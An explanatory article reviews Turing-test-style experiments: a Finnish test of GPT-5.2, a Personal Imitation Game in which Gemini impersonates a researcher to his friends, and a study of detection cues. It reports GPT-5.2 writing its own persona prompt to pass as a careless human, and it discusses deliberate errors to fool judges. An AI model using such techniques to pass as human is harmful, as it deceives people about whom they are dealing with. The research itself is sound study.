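In May 2026, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in Finnish and expected it to fail. Language models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish is very different from formal Finnish. Earlier imitation games had shown that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

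*Cultural Competence in Context* describes a three-party test that 36 people completed. A judge typed a question, saw an answer from another participant beside one from the model, and said which was human. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

The median number of questions was only five, so this experiment was much less like a two-hour interview than it sounds. Every participant was a judge and a foil at the same time, on the same screen, and so spent some of the time answering somebody else's questions. Five exchanges are about as many as in a five-minute game, and fewer than half as many as in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games.

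In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, meaning that they gave their choice the lowest confidence rating. Without the undecided judges, accuracy was 52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 34 to 69 per cent. The result therefore only just meets Turing's 70 per cent mark. If the three undecided judges had all been right, the interval would have extended to about 72 per cent.

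The evidence that GPT-5.2 was indistinguishable from a person is weaker. Segersven and Henttonen had decided beforehand that the model would pass if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That rule is lenient with only 33 verdicts, because if judges could identify the human 60 per cent of the time, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The result does show that judges weren't dependably good at identifying the human, and the model did better than the researchers had expected.

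### The prompt that the model wrote

To reduce their own contribution to the model's performance, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it in a few sentences and asked it to suggest a prompt. Its prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35, chatting casually, who should seem believable and not intelligent or helpful. This person could leave sentences unfinished, forget details or dodge a question, and should avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement.

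Bergen said, in a remark reported by UC San Diego, that models may be better at seeming human than at working out what that requires. GPT-5.2 did come up with a workable character when asked for one. But it is newer than the models Bergen was describing, and researchers had published similar personas by then, so it may have learned from their examples. Segersven and Henttonen did not test GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt, so we can't tell from their results how much difference the character made.

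Segersven and Henttonen added one instruction of their own, to make each of the model's answers about as long as the human's. This stopped judges from using length as a clue, but it also gave the model information about the human's answers that a contestant would not normally have. The researchers say they don't know how much the instruction helped.

### Judges with inside knowledge

Lay judges may not know enough about any subject to notice where a machine's knowledge is shallow. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) describes an imitation test among rock climbers. According to *Cultural Competence in Context*, the language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor predicted this kind of weakness in 2002, but later models may overcome it, since climbers write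 a lot about fear.

Wellyanto and colleagues developed the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge has to tell a particular person from an impostor. They built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 434,000 messages from a decade of his conversations. They also gave it his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years.

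In ten-minute games against the real man, the system won 7 of 20, so his friends were right 65 per cent of the time. The confidence interval is 43 to 82 per cent, which is too wide to show whether they could reliably tell the two apart. The man was also answering two judges at once, which may have made his answers less like his usual ones.

The machine had to pass as somebody the judge knew, which made the experiment harder for it than an ordinary imitation test, but other conditions made it easier. Each game had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions that would have exposed the machine at once. The judges also didn't know that one of the players was a machine. When the researchers asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

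Wellyanto and colleagues also had people imitate one another, providing a comparison with human impostors that Jones and Bergen's experiments lack. In 30 games among groups of friends, judges mistook the human impostor for the real person 13 times (43 per cent), compared with 35 per cent for the machine. The machine did slightly worse than people by a version of Copeland's standard, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the groups were different. In another ten games, the judge had to choose between the machine and a friend imitating the same man. Judges chose the machine seven times, which is also consistent with guessing.

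Two similar projects that Wellyanto and colleagues describe suggest that familiarity matters. In one, judges ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a certain person. AI methods failed when the judges were acquaintances of that person but did far better when they were strangers. In the other, judges who knew the person talked to a single partner, and the best system passed as that person 44 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, so a current one might imitate an individual better. None of this measures how well an AI expert would identify a machine that only has to pass as a human, rather than as a particular person.

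### Clues that people miss

A judge can fail because the machine's answers contain no usable clue or because the judge overlooks one. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations in experiments with more than 3,800 human judges. The judges read a short story involving something like deception or irony, then two written answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a language model. Some judges had to find the human's answer and others the machine's.

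People did better than chance against both generations of OpenAI's models but found the newer one much harder to tell from a human. When they had to pick out the human's answer, their sensitivity (d′) was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. The GPT-5 score corresponds to 55 to 58 per cent correct, depending on how the researchers defined d′ for paired choices.

The answers still contained clues. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition, and it separated GPT-5's answers from people's about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4's. GPT-5 also distinguished machine answers from human ones far better than people did, with a d′ of about 2. It treated dense punctuation and repetition as signs of a machine and typing errors as signs of a person, which was correct for these answers.

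So a model can be nearly indistinguishable from a person to lay judges while still leaving clear traces in its text. A practised judge might learn to use these traces. But a persona prompt can easily change typing errors and punctuation, so a machine that made mistakes on purpose might fool a judge who relied on them in a live test. The judges in this study also couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the results are better evidence that judges have room to improve than of how much an expert would improve in conversation.

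Against GPT-5, people's d′ was 0.77 when they were asked to find the machine's answer, almost three times as high as when they were asked to find the human's. The difference is surprising because every pair contained one of each, which makes the two tasks logically equivalent. Jones and Bergen asked their judges which candidate was human. If the same effect occurs in conversation, those judges might have done better looking for the machine, but nobody can tell from written answers how much better.

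### Questions that help and questions that mislead

Judges gave 178 verdicts after individual questions, and Segersven and Henttonen sorted these by the evidence each judge relied on. The scores below use the earlier scale, on which 0 means chance and 1 means always right.

| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| signs of a personal self, such as memories, emotions and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
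| language, such as slang, grammar and spelling | 58 | −0.35 |
| known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| contact with the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Language was by far the most misleading cue. Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, in 23 verdicts altogether. Only 2 of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. One judge asked what advice the candidates would give their ten-year-old selves. One candidate said to stop worrying about what others think, and the other said to start exercising earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as human because the answer had a missing comma and a colloquial verb, without considering that the second answer was much more specific.

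The judges' mistake was understandable. In earlier imitation games, where people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, language was consistently the best clue, because outsiders got local expressions wrong. GPT-5.2 evidently made too few such mistakes for judges to identify it this way. The judges' errors also suggest that they were paying attention, since they would have been right more often by guessing. The Finnish test had no weak machine like ELIZA to check this.

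Style also misled some friends in the Personal Imitation Game. Five of the seven who chose the machine over the real man said they had relied on it. Others became suspicious because the machine overdid the imitation, using too many emojis or the same greeting three times. One noticed that the machine used the man's favourite exclamation at the beginning of a conversation, though he usually saved it for the end. Judges may therefore do better to ask whether a candidate's style suits the context than whether it sounds human.

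The results on personal questions seem to conflict, but the studies classified different things. Jones and Bergen sorted their five-minute games by what the judge asked, and asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Segersven and Henttonen sorted verdicts by what the judge noticed in the answers, and their Finnish judges did slightly better than chance when they relied on memories, emotions and tastes. A personal question may therefore help a judge who compares the content of the answers but not one who looks at their punctuation. The Finnish judges who used this kind of evidence at some point were also less confident in their final verdicts, although it was a more accurate guide than language.

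Evasive answers are another useful sign. Some of the most accurate reasons that Jones and Bergen's judges gave concerned how directly a candidate handled questions, for example that it always asked a question back. One of the friends in the Personal Imitation Game complained of not getting a direct answer, and another said that a single message had responded to everything at once, like a summary. The system also ignored an insult that the real man would have challenged and a reference to a shared trip to New Orleans. These are failures to react to what somebody has just said, so a longer conversation gives judges more chances to see them.

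Questions based on how language models work look most promising for an expert. They had the highest score in the Finnish test, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Similar tricks had worked best for Jones and Bergen's judges, perhaps because better judges tried them. But developers can train a model to resist a known trick, so an expert would have to keep finding new ones.

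The Finnish categories are only a rough guide. The two researchers initially disagreed about 39 per cent of the verdicts and settled those by discussion. The smallest categories are also too small to show anything.

### How far these tests are from two hours

In the fifteen-minute replication, judges had an average of seven and a half minutes with each candidate, a sixteenth of the time the 2002 bet allows. If the judges' true accuracy against LLaMa was 52 per cent, the top of its confidence interval, and every exchange added independent evidence, two-hour interviews would raise that accuracy to only about 59 per cent, still within Turing's 70 per cent limit.

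This projection assumes that the second hour of a test would be like the first few minutes. But a machine would have to keep an invented life consistent over thousands of words, and the judge could go back to earlier answers to look for contradictions. The Finnish model's prompt allowed it to forget details and change its mind, which is harmless over five questions but might look strange over a hundred. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more as future work.

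Not all recent experiments use longer interviews. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into chat rooms of four, where everyone talked for three minutes and then tried to identify the humans. This format tests whether a machine can join in a group conversation, but leaves very little time to question anyone.

The foils in these experiments fell as far short of the strictest standard as the judges did. Metaculus's long adversarial test requires expert foils, but these were ordinary participants, some of whom were judging another game at the same time. An expert foil who knew that models are good at slang, for instance, would not rely on it to seem human.

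The pass marks are less of an obstacle. A perfect imitator would have more than an even chance of passing under both the bet's rules for a single trial and Metaculus's definition. GPT-5 would do better still if it kept its 59 per cent win rate against each foil for two hours, but no one has tested whether it could do so against determined experts.

| Test | Time or amount of questioning | Judges | Human foils | Pass mark |
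|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 bet | two hours with each candidate | three, expertise not required | three | two judges call the machine human, and its median rank matches or beats two foils |
| Metaculus's long adversarial test | at least two hours | AI experts | AI experts | half the judges rate it above at least 20% of foils |
| Fifteen-minute replication by Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes shared between two candidates | paid lay people | one paid lay person | win rate not significantly below 50% |
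| Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* | median of five questions | lay volunteers | one lay volunteer | final accuracy not significantly different from chance |
| Personal Imitation Game by Wellyanto and colleagues | up to 10 minutes shared between two candidates | friends, unaware of the machine | the man being imitated | none, but human impostors give a comparison |
| Written answers in Zhao and colleagues | one pair of answers at a time, no questions | lay people | one person's written answer | none |
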